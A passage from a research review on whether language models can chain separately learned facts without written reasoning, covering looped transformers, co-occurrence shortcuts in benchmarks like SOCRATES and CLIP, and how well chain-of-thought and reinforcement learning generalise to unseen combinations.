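Several details fit this reading. Sentences that named the friend didn't help on their own, perhaps because the model could then predict the city from the friend's name without connecting the city to Marcus. In the best run, a breakdown by type of fact shows only 60% accuracy at naming someone's friend. A model that first identified the friend should not do better than that on questions about the friend's attributes, yet this one scored 76%. This is only a hint, because the breakdown is inconsistent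 with the 99% accuracy on single facts overall. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that their added text produced associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. If so, their models never learned to chain facts, and the experiment can't show what a model that had learned to do so would need.

Another limit of the study is that all the models were small, and the results for the added text come from the smallest of them. All of the text was synthetic, and every chain ran through a friend or an enemy.

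### Why the second fact has to be familiar

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) looked inside pretrained models for the point where chaining fails. Their main result, as summarised by Venuto and Venuto (2026) in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, was that the models found the bridge in early layers but made the second hop only later. When Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the models more layers to work with, they corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

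In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts, and continued long after the models had fitted the training data. The models eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions, a late improvement known as grokking, but only when both facts had already appeared in other training chains. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), Ye, Yao and colleagues found a third stage after memorisation and this first kind of generalisation. With still more training, their models could use a fact that had appeared in no training chain to begin a new chain, but not to end one.

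Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this asymmetry in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts about an artificial world, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop chains built from only 95% of those facts, so the other 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own. Each hop in a test question could use either a fact from the chained 95% (familiar) or one from the other 5% (unchained), which gave four kinds of question.

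| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 100% | 100% |
| Unchained | Familiar | over 80% | 97% |
| Familiar | Unchained | near 0% | 97% |
| Unchained | Unchained | near 0% | 84% |

The last column shows results for a modified network, which the next subsection describes. The ordinary model had learned every fact, but its success depended on whether the second fact had appeared in a chain.

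The story of Russ and Hay shows why. Suppose the question reaches the model as three symbols: Russ, spouse, birthplace. The lower layers combine "Russ" with "spouse" to form a representation of Hay. The upper layers then have to combine Hay with "birthplace" to get Showing. But when the model learned Hay's birthplace as a separate fact, it saw "Hay, birthplace", and the lower layers could do the whole lookup. The upper layers only had to turn the result into output. So only chains that end with this fact train the upper layers to look up Hay's birthplace.

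An unchained fact is less of a problem as the first hop because the lower layers process it in the same way whether or not another hop follows. Their representation of Hay must also be similar across different facts so that the upper layers can use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the bridge's representation in one question with a representation of the same entity taken from an unrelated fact. Early in training, the swap led to wrong answers. Later, the model answered correctly despite the swap, first with representations from familiar facts and then with those from unchained ones. Accuracy on the matching test questions rose at about the same times.

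Two further measurements support the claim about the upper layers. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5, as one would expect if the answer were already present. The formula fitted much less well for two-hop questions. Blocking layers 6 to 8 from drawing on earlier positions in the question hardly changed accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

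The most direct evidence that the model fails because its upper layers can't look up unchained facts comes from Zhang and colleagues. They converted these facts into the internal form that the upper layers receive and trained only those layers on them. Accuracy on questions with an unchained second fact rose substantially, although the model had seen no new chains. This is hard to explain if the missing lookup wasn't the problem.

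These models still trained on many chains. A world of this kind contains about 722,000 possible chains made only of familiar facts (38,000 facts, each followed by 19 others on average), and the model trained on well over a third of them. Ordinary text probably contains far fewer chains for most facts.

### Using the same layers twice

If the lower layers can look up Hay's birthplace and the upper layers can't, one solution is to have them share parameters. A looped architecture does this by passing the signal through the same block of layers twice. Zhang and colleagues gave the bottom four and top four layers of their model identical parameters, so whatever the network learns about Hay's birthplace for the first pass is also available on the second.

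This works only if the first pass outputs the bridge in a form the block can accept as input. Looped training appears to produce such a form. The researchers compared the internal representation of a bridge at layer 5 with that of the same entity at layer 1 when it is part of the question. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

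Accuracy on questions with an unchained second fact rose from almost zero to 97% when the first fact was familiar, and to 84% when it wasn't. An appendix to the same paper gives the second figure as about 60%, so that result is uncertain. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the looped model scored 79% and 66% on the same two tests. A looped model with only four layers scored about 10% when both facts were unchained, so a looped model still needs to be reasonably deep.

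The researchers also tried to get the same benefit without sharing parameters, by feeding all the single facts directly into the upper half of the network as extra training. This almost completely fixed the failures on questions with a familiar first fact and an unchained second one. But accuracy in the opposite case fell from over 80% to about 6%, probably because the extra training disturbed the shared representations those questions depend on.

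Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that sharing parameters between layers helped their grokked models chain facts that had not been chained in training. According to Venuto and Venuto, Kohli and colleagues (2026) have since shown that looped models can handle longer chains than they trained on if they run the loop more times, and Fu and colleagues (2026) found a further bottleneck in how such models represent intermediate results.

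### Does every fact need its own chained examples?

The four-way division helps reconcile results that at first seem to conflict. Karmim and colleagues kept friends and enemies within each group, so they never asked about an unexposed person with an exposed friend. Every question about unexposed people used two facts that had not appeared in a training chain. The same was true of the test questions about fully invented couples in Balesni and colleagues' study. Both studies therefore tested the hardest of the four cases, and both found accuracy at chance.

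No chain had ever included Nadia, but people write about her programming language, Scala, in many ways, and pretraining may well have included sentences that refer to its creator through some other description of the language. If so, the 20% success rate is a weaker version of the result for an unchained first fact and a familiar second one. This is an inference, because nobody has counted how often such chains occur in Llama's training text. Still, the experiment rules out the broadest version of the exposure claim, that both facts must have appeared in chains.

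Venuto and Venuto challenge the narrower version too. They used a similar artificial world with 200 entities and again left 5% of the facts out of every training chain. They then showed the model all the facts a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front of each that moved it to the position the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. The model saw no additional chains, yet its accuracy on questions made of unchained facts rose from near zero to 100%.

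The model apparently needed to learn chaining from some facts, and it needed a common format that linked those facts to the rest. It failed when Venuto and Venuto used the new format only for the unchained facts, and also when they used the format for every fact but removed the two-hop examples. When only some of the unchained facts had the new format, the improvement was partial.

So a model can use a fact in a chain even if that fact has never appeared in one before, at least in a small artificial world. It is less clear why the placeholder works. Zhang and colleagues' explanation doesn't obviously predict it, since the lower layers could still do the whole lookup at the new position. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the shared format makes the network more likely to process both sets of facts in the same way. The method may not work on ordinary text, where facts already appear at every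 position in a document.

The exposure claim is therefore limited to ordinary training, where standard transformers that see a fact only in isolation usually can't use it as the second hop. For facts from distant fields, this suggests that the second fact deserves more attention than the first. A question that starts from an obscure compound and ends with a well-known Nobel laureate should be easier than one that starts from the laureate and ends with the compound, even if the two pairs co-occur equally rarely. No experiment has tested that prediction on real fields.

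### What large models can do

Results from small models trained on symbols may be weak evidence about commercial systems. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested a range of commercial systems on real facts that are seldom chained. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to use a number from chemistry to find a fact about literature, and it must answer immediately. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

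| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four hops. For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro figures, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and Opus 4 scored 17%.

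The Gemini results call for some caution because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong whenever the model returned any reasoning, but he notes a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without showing it. He also tried to keep the facts unrelated, but unlike Yang and colleagues with SOCRATES, he didn't check them against a collection of training text. The results also depended on the choice of facts. On a set he expected to be more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%.

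Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5. But scores have risen a lot overall since GPT-4, and the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so later models may score higher.

Greenblatt's other tests suggest that the second lookup is still the difficult part. He asked models to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which somebody died. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these right when the prompt repeated the question five times. Its accuracy dropped to 7.3% when he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro went from 89% to 36%. A model can recall two numbers in parallel and add them, but to name the element it has to use the unwritten sum to look up another fact. The upper layers in the small models failed to learn this operation. The extra step also makes the problem longer, so the comparison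 doesn't isolate the cause.

Size alone doesn't guarantee that a model can join separately learned facts without writing the steps. *Physics of Language Models* trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general text.

None of the networks in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question, even though the prompt supplied every fact. The prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each person with someone else born in the same year, and the model had to give the birth year of one of the matched people. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as those networks, beat chance when Balesni and colleagues put facts about couples into its prompt. The two tests differ in wording and the models differ in training, so parameter count is only part of the explanation.

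According to Karmim and colleagues, *Language Models Can Learn Implicit Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn to chain more facts internally, but that the data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops. The number of possible chains grows similarly. In the world that Zhang and colleagues built, 40,000 facts form about 800,000 two-hop chains and 16 million three-hop chains. A model that learned a general rule for chaining facts would need to see only a fraction of these, but training on short chains doesn't necessarily teach it one. In Karmim and colleagues' biographies, the exposed people appeared in many two-hop sentences, but accuracy on three-hop questions about them never rose above 2%.

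## How much apparent success comes from facts having appeared together?

When a model answers a two-hop question directly and correctly, it may have combined the two facts, or it may have learned that the question's subject and the answer tend to appear together. Early measurements didn't separate these possibilities. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed on combined questions whose parts they could answer. The researchers called this the compositionality gap, measured as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly (100% minus composability).

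*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap again in newer models. Each model saw ten solved examples, such as book titles with their authors' birth years, and then had to give one more answer. The figures below pool 100 questions from each of four tasks. Two tasks chain facts, going from a park to its country's capital and from a book to its author's birth year. The other two require translating a word's opposite into Spanish and doing a short calculation.

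| Models compared | Gap, first model | Gap, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini still had a gap even though they could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. Size helped up to a point, but Llama 3 405B did no better than Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for comparing kinds of model than for judging current systems.

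The true gap may be larger than these figures, because some questions in the wider set of 18 tasks are easy to answer without joining facts. One goes from Mount Rainier National Park to the United States and then to Washington, D.C. Another goes from the Toyota Alphard, a minivan, to the carmaker Toyota and then to its headquarters in the city of Toyota. A model can answer that one by copying "Toyota" from the question.

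### Two ways around the bridge

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge between the two facts is 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States.

One shortcut is to associate the head entity directly with the answer. Johansson is an American actress, so many documents contain both her name and her country's name. A model that has learned this association can answer "United States" without finding the year or knowing anything about the Olympics.

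The other shortcut is to guess the answer from the relation alone, ignoring Johansson. The United States has hosted 4 of the 30 Summer Games held up to 2024, more than any other country, so it is the best guess for a model that uses only the fact that the question is about Olympic hosts.

Both shortcuts fail for a question about Emma Stone, another American actress, who was born in 1988, because they still lead to the United States when the correct answer is South Korea. A tester who asked only about Johansson could not tell a model that chains facts from one that doesn't.

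The difference also matters when facts change. Suppose Nintendo appoints a new chief executive and a developer corrects that one fact in a model. If the model works out who runs the company behind a games console by first identifying Nintendo, its answer will change too. If it has stored a separate association between the console and the old chief executive, it will keep giving the old name.

### How SOCRATES removes the shortcuts

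Yang and colleagues designed SOCRATES (Findings of ACL 2025) to block both routes. They first looked for combinations of relations that give writers little reason to mention the head entity and the answer together. They then searched 4.8 billion documents and excluded any question whose head entity and answer appeared together in even one of them.

This filter excludes almost all pairs of famous things, because they are likely to appear in the same document by chance. If a head entity appears in 10,000 documents and the answer appears in one million, we would expect about two documents to contain both by chance alone. If each appears in a million, we would expect about 208. Most of the surviving pairs must therefore include at least one fairly obscure member, so SOCRATES is a better guide to how models handle obscure pairs than to how they handle the well-known subjects that people often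 ask about.

The document filter doesn't prevent a model from guessing the answer from the relation, so the researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without the head entity. They then removed questions where part of a name reveals the answer, as in the Toyota question. They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions.

The best models reached a latent composability above 80% when the bridge was a country, but only about 5 to 6% when it was a year. Written chaining varied much less between kinds of bridge, so the models could use the relevant facts about years when they had room to write them down.

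The country result is good evidence that models can chain facts internally without having seen the head entity and the answer together. Researchers can also rule out remembered associations by training a model on invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did, but a model may handle facts from brief extra training differently from those it learned in pretraining. SOCRATES avoids this problem by testing real facts that models learned in pretraining.

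### Why countries are easier than years

The most likely explanation, which Yang and colleagues also suspect, is that writers chain facts through countries far more often than through years, so models get more practice using countries as the input to a second hop. Zhang and colleagues found that small models needed to have seen the second fact in chains during training. If large models have the same requirement, facts about countries will usually meet it, but facts about years often won't.

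The results of Karmim and colleagues also fit this explanation. Even when a model had answered both parts of a question correctly, success remained very low for people whose facts no training chain had used. However, their models had 100,000 possible bridges to choose from, while a quiz question is likely to involve one of only about 200 countries or a few hundred years. Since there are about as many likely countries as likely years, the number of candidates can't explain the difference between the two.

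Names may also help models identify countries. A Finnish surname or a university's Portuguese name narrows down the country even if the model only weakly remembers the person or university. Names are less informative about birth years. A model that uses such a hint is partly guessing on the first hop, but its second hop is real because it still goes through the country. This is my own conjecture about SOCRATES, and testing it would require comparing names that hint at a country with names that don't.

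Measurements inside the models show that they often fail to represent the bridge in the harder cases. Yang and colleagues found that models represented it more often for the kinds of question on which they had higher composability. So at least some of the trouble with years seems to begin before the second lookup. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that models lack practice with the second hop, can't account for that part on its own.

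Years are no longer such a barrier. Many of the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* go through a number or a year. On the two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, not far from the 5% in the SOCRATES result for years, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. The two tests use different questions, and only SOCRATES limits its score to facts that each model knows. Still, the 5% figure shouldn't be quoted as a limit on what language models can do.

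Ryan Greenblatt, who built the newer test, left out phrases common enough to serve as another name for the bridge. For example, "17th US president" is nearly interchangeable with "Andrew Johnson", so asking for the 17th president's birthday amounts to a single-hop question. A filter that checks only whether the head entity appears beside the answer won't catch this.

His post also contains a possible case of leakage. In January 2023, Leo Gao set up a public prediction market on whether models would be able to name, without written reasoning, the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, because 76 plus 6 is 82. Gemini 3 Pro got it right about 80% of the time, compared with 36% on newly generated questions of the same kind. Greenblatt attributes the gap either to the question being a little easier than the others, since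 6 is a small and familiar number, or to luck. But the question had been public for almost three years, and the answer may have been in the training data. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 failed it on all 128 attempts, so if the answer leaked, it didn't help them.

### What a stand-in corpus can establish

The SOCRATES documents only stand in for the models' real training data, so a pair that never appears together in them may still appear together in text that the search didn't cover. The pair may also appear together under other names. A search for "United States" can miss a document that says only "America", unless the search includes both names.

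These leaks all raise the score, so the low result for years is more reliable than the high result for countries. If some of the year questions leaked, true composability for years was lower than 5%.

For leakage to explain the 80% result on country questions, about 79% of those questions would have to have leaked. This assumes that models could really chain only 5% of the country questions and answered every leaked question correctly (0.79 + 0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.80). That much leakage is very unlikely, because the researchers had already removed every pair that appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. A smaller leak is quite possible, so the exact figure is less reliable than the size of the difference.

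The filter is also too strict in that it removes pairs of names that appear in the same long document, such as a list of events or a newspaper archive, even when no sentence relates them. The model had little chance to learn an association from such documents.

A corpus other than the model's own training data can still be good enough for estimating how common things are in general. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applies counts from Dolma, the public collection of text behind the OLMo models, to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose overlap with Dolma is unknown. Such estimates can be accurate enough even when many documents are missing, but a single missing document can make it false to claim that two particular names never appeared together.

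### Right answers with no visible bridge

Another way to look for shortcuts is to check whether the model represents the bridge before it reaches the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with the logit lens, which translates the network's internal state at each layer into a ranking of words. If a model works out an author's birth year by first identifying the author, the author's name should rise in the ranking before the year does.

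The study covered only cases in which the model, a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, could get both steps right. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite usually showed up in the middle layers, as expected if the model was chaining the two steps. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director hardly ever showed up, even though the final answer was right. Across all tasks, 82% of cases had either a strong trace of the intermediate answer or almost none.

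The presence of the bridge was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22 across tasks, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none). So on ordinary questions, a right answer is weak evidence that the model took the intermediate step. In SOCRATES, by contrast, the bridge appeared more often where composability was higher. Models plausibly need the bridge more when they can't use shortcuts, but the two studies used different questions and measures, so their results can't be compared closely.

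The researchers tried to turn the numbers that represent a question's subject into those that represent its answer by adding the same fixed shift for every question in a task. The better this worked, the less trace the model showed of an intermediate step (r² = 0.65). The researchers suggest that training conditions could produce such a direct relation, but they did not count how often the subjects and answers had appeared together.

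A missing trace is also weaker evidence than a visible one, because the network may represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't translate into a name. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and with an experiment that altered the internal states, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model that takes a direct route may also have learned a general relation between films and years that happens to work for many directors, rather than memorising each pair.

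### Co-occurrence and accuracy in image models

This evidence shows that shortcuts exist, but not how accuracy changes as two things appear together more often. The clearest measurements of that come from models that work with images. Qu and Xie studied CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and names the object in a picture by picking the label whose text fits best. The version they tested was trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, so they could calculate the PMI of each pair of words. PMI measures how much more often two words share a caption than chance predicts.

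An image generator drew 200,000 pictures, each of which combined an object that CLIP had to name with another thing. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things appear together than chance would predict. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97.

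The correlation of 0.97 must come from averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI. CLIP either names an object correctly or it doesn't, so a 14-point difference in accuracy between the extremes could never produce so high a correlation picture by picture. PMI predicts very well which groups will be harder, but it predicts rather little about any one picture.

Like CLIP, the image generator learned from captioned images, so it may draw unusual combinations badly. CLIP would then score worse for a reason unrelated to its own training. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted a small picture of something else into real photographs, covering at most 10% of the original. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap between high and low PMI was still 10 points. I find this version more convincing because the object to be named was always in a real photograph.

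Larger models hardly reduced the effect. The gap on the generated pictures was 14.8 points for the smallest version of CLIP and 13.4 for the largest. Additional training on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on such photographs from 10 points to 1, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures. CLIP had apparently learned to handle pasted objects without getting better at unusual combinations in general.

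Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model and answers questions about pictures. They averaged PMI over all pairs of words in a question and its answer. This average had a correlation with accuracy of 0.70 on a test that involves reading text in pictures and 0.62 on open-ended general questions. These correlations are weaker than the one for CLIP, but the accuracy gap between high and low PMI was 15 points on both tests.

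They repeated the test with a LLaVA model that uses OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret. PMI values from LAION-400M predicted its accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.73. This supports using a public corpus to estimate which combinations are common in a private one.

LLaVA also showed a bias that looks much like guessing from association. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", it was more likely to answer "yes" when the things in the question often appeared together in captions. Asked whether there is a fork beside the plate, a model with this bias will tend to say yes without relying much on the picture. This raises its score on such questions, so the score overstates how well the model identifies what is in the picture.

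None of these tasks requires chained inference. Naming a broom in a picture doesn't involve a second fact or a bridge to one, and most visual questions are about what is in the image. The results show that a familiar thing can be harder to recognise among things it rarely appears with, but not how much rare co-occurrence lowers the accuracy of a two-hop conclusion.

The evidence is mixed even for images. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on photographs of objects that had never all appeared together in the models' training data. The models found the right photograph for a caption about as well with these new combinations as with known ones, and were only slightly worse with the new ones at finding the right caption for a photograph.

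The number of times each object had appeared on its own predicted success well. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these counts with a geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of their product. Two objects seen 10,000 times each get the same value as one seen a million times and one seen 100 times. A rare object therefore lowers the combination's predicted success, however common its partner is.

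The disagreement with Qu and Xie is probably smaller than it looks. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a combination as new if its full set of objects had never appeared together, so a photograph with a dog, a sofa and a lamp could qualify even if every pair among them was common. They also used ordinary photographs, in which the objects usually belong together, while Qu and Xie deliberately included odd pairs. Finding a photograph from a full caption also gives a model more clues than naming one object does. CLIP may well handle new combinations of kitchen objects but still struggle with a muffin on a rifle, one of Qu and Xie's generated scenes.

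### Counts from open text corpora

Some language models, such as the OLMo family, have public training data, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares these counts for OLMo with how reliably the model recalls the facts. The probability of a correct answer rises roughly with the logarithm of the frequency, so going from 10 appearances to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The relation is visible early in training and grows stronger later.

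*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measures how well a single linear formula captures each of several relations inside a model, such as the one between a country and its currency. The quality of the formula correlated at 0.82 with how often the two members of a pair had appeared together. It correlated less strongly with how often the first and second members had each appeared, at 0.66 and 0.59. The formula became almost exact after far fewer joint appearances in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and GPT-J, another open model, than in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, but three models are too few to show that size was the reason.

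Both studies concern single facts, but the second suggests how a two-hop question could become a one-hop question. If frequent co-occurrence gives a model a simple formula for getting from one thing to another, it could do the same for a head entity and an answer that are two hops apart. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models tend to skip the bridge precisely where such a simple relation exists. Together, these findings suggest that a model that has often read about a film alongside its director's birth year may come to treat the pair as one fact, though neither study tested this.

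To test the effect of co-occurrence, researchers could take a model with open training data and, for each chained question, count how often the training text contains the first fact, the second fact, and the head entity together with the answer. They could then compare questions whose single facts are equally common but whose head entity and answer appear together never, rarely or often. SOCRATES can't be used for this comparison because it includes only questions whose head entity and answer never appear together in the documents searched. It shows that models can succeed without co-occurrence, but not how much co-occurrence adds to their scores on everyday questions.

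## Does written reasoning hold up on combinations missing from its training?

A model can connect two things that never appear together in its training data by writing out the steps between them, provided it has learned each link. But it also has to learn how to write a chain of steps. A model trained on many worked chains about countries and capitals may have learned a general method of using the answer to one question as the input to the next. Or it may only be able to complete chains that closely resemble those examples. The difference matters for distant fields because few texts contain worked chains that join them.

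### Two operations on a string of letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* tests this on an artificial task. The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew every chain the models had seen. Each problem gives a short string of letters and two operations to apply in order. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. Shifting moves the first letter to the end. Rotating LAMP gives YNZC, and shifting that gives NZCY. The models had to write the intermediate string before the final one.

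Two operations can be combined into four two-step chains. The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations from their training. When they were trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth, they got the whole chain right 0.01% of the time. Scoring the written steps and the final answers separately shows what went wrong.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written steps correct | Final answer correct |
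|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Rotating twice should turn LAMP into YNZC and then back into LAMP. The models wrote YNZC correctly but then, according to the researchers, followed the most similar combination they had seen, rotating and then shifting, which gives NZCY. In the last two rows, the models applied the operations in the order they had learned instead of the order in the question. They reached the right answers despite the wrong steps because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

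The researchers also varied the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on one-step problems could not solve two-step ones. Inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol in the question also lowered accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because deleting a letter from the string removes something the correct answer depends on.

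Fine-tuning easily repaired the failure on new combinations. Accuracy rose quickly even when the missing combination made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The models had probably learned most of what they needed and lacked only some practice in combining it.

The paper also gives a theorem that links errors to how far the test differs from the training data:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

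R_test and R_train are the average losses on test and training problems, B is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance Δ runs from 0, when each kind of problem is equally common in training and test, to 1, when training and test problems don't overlap. If the tested combination never appears in training, Δ is 1 and the middle term is 2B. Since the loss can never exceed B, the theorem is then consistent with any result from perfect success to complete failure. The evidence against written reasoning on new combinations therefore comes from the experiments.

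### Small models and large ones

Results from a small model trained only on letter puzzles may not apply to a large model trained on a vast range of text. A model trained on three combinations can fit them all by learning three separate procedures. A model trained on thousands of kinds of chain is more likely to learn a general method, because it would otherwise need far too many separate procedures.

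The researchers tested part of this objection. Models trained from scratch behaved similarly at sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the puzzles. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

The test is weaker evidence about the effect of broad experience. Before fine-tuning, the two pretrained models answered the puzzles at random, so they learned the task from the same narrow examples as the small models. It doesn't show how well a large model would combine operations it had already used in many settings. The researchers list the difference between their symbols and natural language as a limitation.

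### Facts left out of the worked examples

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* reports a more encouraging result for facts. Its artificial world has 32 people and 32 relations, which make 1,024 facts. One plain sentence states that Nevaeh Tristan Kay's assessor is Jesse Alexis McCann, and another that McCann's trainer is Delaney Emma Chadwick. A worked example contains the question of who is the trainer of Kay's assessor, then both facts, then the answer.

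The researchers trained a 12-million-parameter model on different proportions of plain sentences and worked examples, withholding some pairings of a person with a relation from the worked examples only. On test chains of two to four hops that relied on withheld pairings, some mixture always gave higher accuracy than either kind of text alone.

Low accuracy has a different cause at each extreme. A model trained only on worked examples has no way to learn the withheld facts, while one trained only on plain sentences learns the facts but isn't trained to use one answer in the next question.

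The researchers worked out the best balance for a simplified model early in its training. The amount by which training reduces its error on withheld facts, when they come up after the first step of a chain, is roughly proportional to

g(β) = β × (1 − β) × [β + (1 − β) / (pL)]

Here β is the weight that training gives to plain facts, L is the number of hops, and p is the share of facts that the worked chains use. The product includes β because the model learns withheld facts only from plain sentences, and 1 − β because it learns to continue past the first step only from worked chains. The bracket measures how well the model learns the facts inside those chains, which it needs to know to learn from the chains. If training uses only one kind of text, β or 1 − β is zero, and so is the product.

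| Hops | Best weight for plain facts, 30% withheld | Best weight for plain facts, 70% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

These values follow from the formula. The best weight for plain sentences falls as the chains leave out more facts. Chains that use fewer facts repeat each one more often, so the model learns those facts well from the chains and relies less on plain sentences. Longer chains raise the best weight because they spread their training over more steps. The experiments with full transformers mostly followed this pattern, although several mixtures were often about equally good.

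Withholding more pairings also lowered the best accuracy any mixture reached. Part of the drop probably comes from harder test questions. If the withheld pairings are spread at random, a four-hop test question contains about 1.6 of them on average when 30% are withheld, and 2.8 when 70% are. The worked examples also become less varied. With two hops and 70% withheld, only 2,921 different training chains are possible, so some of the 3,000 examples are repeats.

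The design makes transfer easier than it would be in ordinary text. A worked solution states each fact in the same words as the plain sentence, so once the model has written "Jesse Alexis McCann's trainer is", it only has to complete a sentence it has already learned. A chemistry paper and a legal argument are unlikely to match so closely in wording. Training also lasted only 300 steps, and longer training might shrink the differences between mixtures.

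In a further test on real mathematical text, the researchers trained models of 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each and measured their loss on solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard test set. The loss was 1.785 with web pages alone and 1.608 when worked solutions made up 20% of the text. With worked solutions alone it was 7.513, largely because the training repeated the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. In a separate set of runs, saving the solutions for the last fifth of training raised the loss from 1.744 to 2.411. These results support mixing the two kinds of text from the start, but the researchers didn't withhold particular combinations, so the results don't measure transfer to new ones.

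### Practising the parts or practising the combination

The models in all these experiments learned by imitating text. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to improve written reasoning. In this method, a model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model can learn to combine skills it already has. Each skill was a function that changed a string of letters in a fixed way. The model first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another, and tested it on combinations it had not seen.

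The model learned to solve the new combinations, including some with more than two functions, though it had trained on two at most. The skill also carried over to a different task on which the model had practised no combinations, as long as it already had that task's basic skills. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems had none of these effects. This transfer between tasks is the best evidence among the results on written reasoning that chaining can be a general skill.

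The result depended on training the model to combine functions. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it only on single functions, it became very good at those but still failed to combine them.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern in a different kind of task. Their problems involve data structures, such as lists. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which makes [1, 2, 4, 3] when counting starts from 0. A combined problem involves several insertions and deletions in order. They trained one version of each model only on single-step problems and another only on combined problems, for the same number of training steps.

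Training on combined problems improved performance on both combined and single-step problems. Training on single steps improved performance on single steps but helped little or not at all when a problem mixed insertions with deletions. The pattern appeared in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

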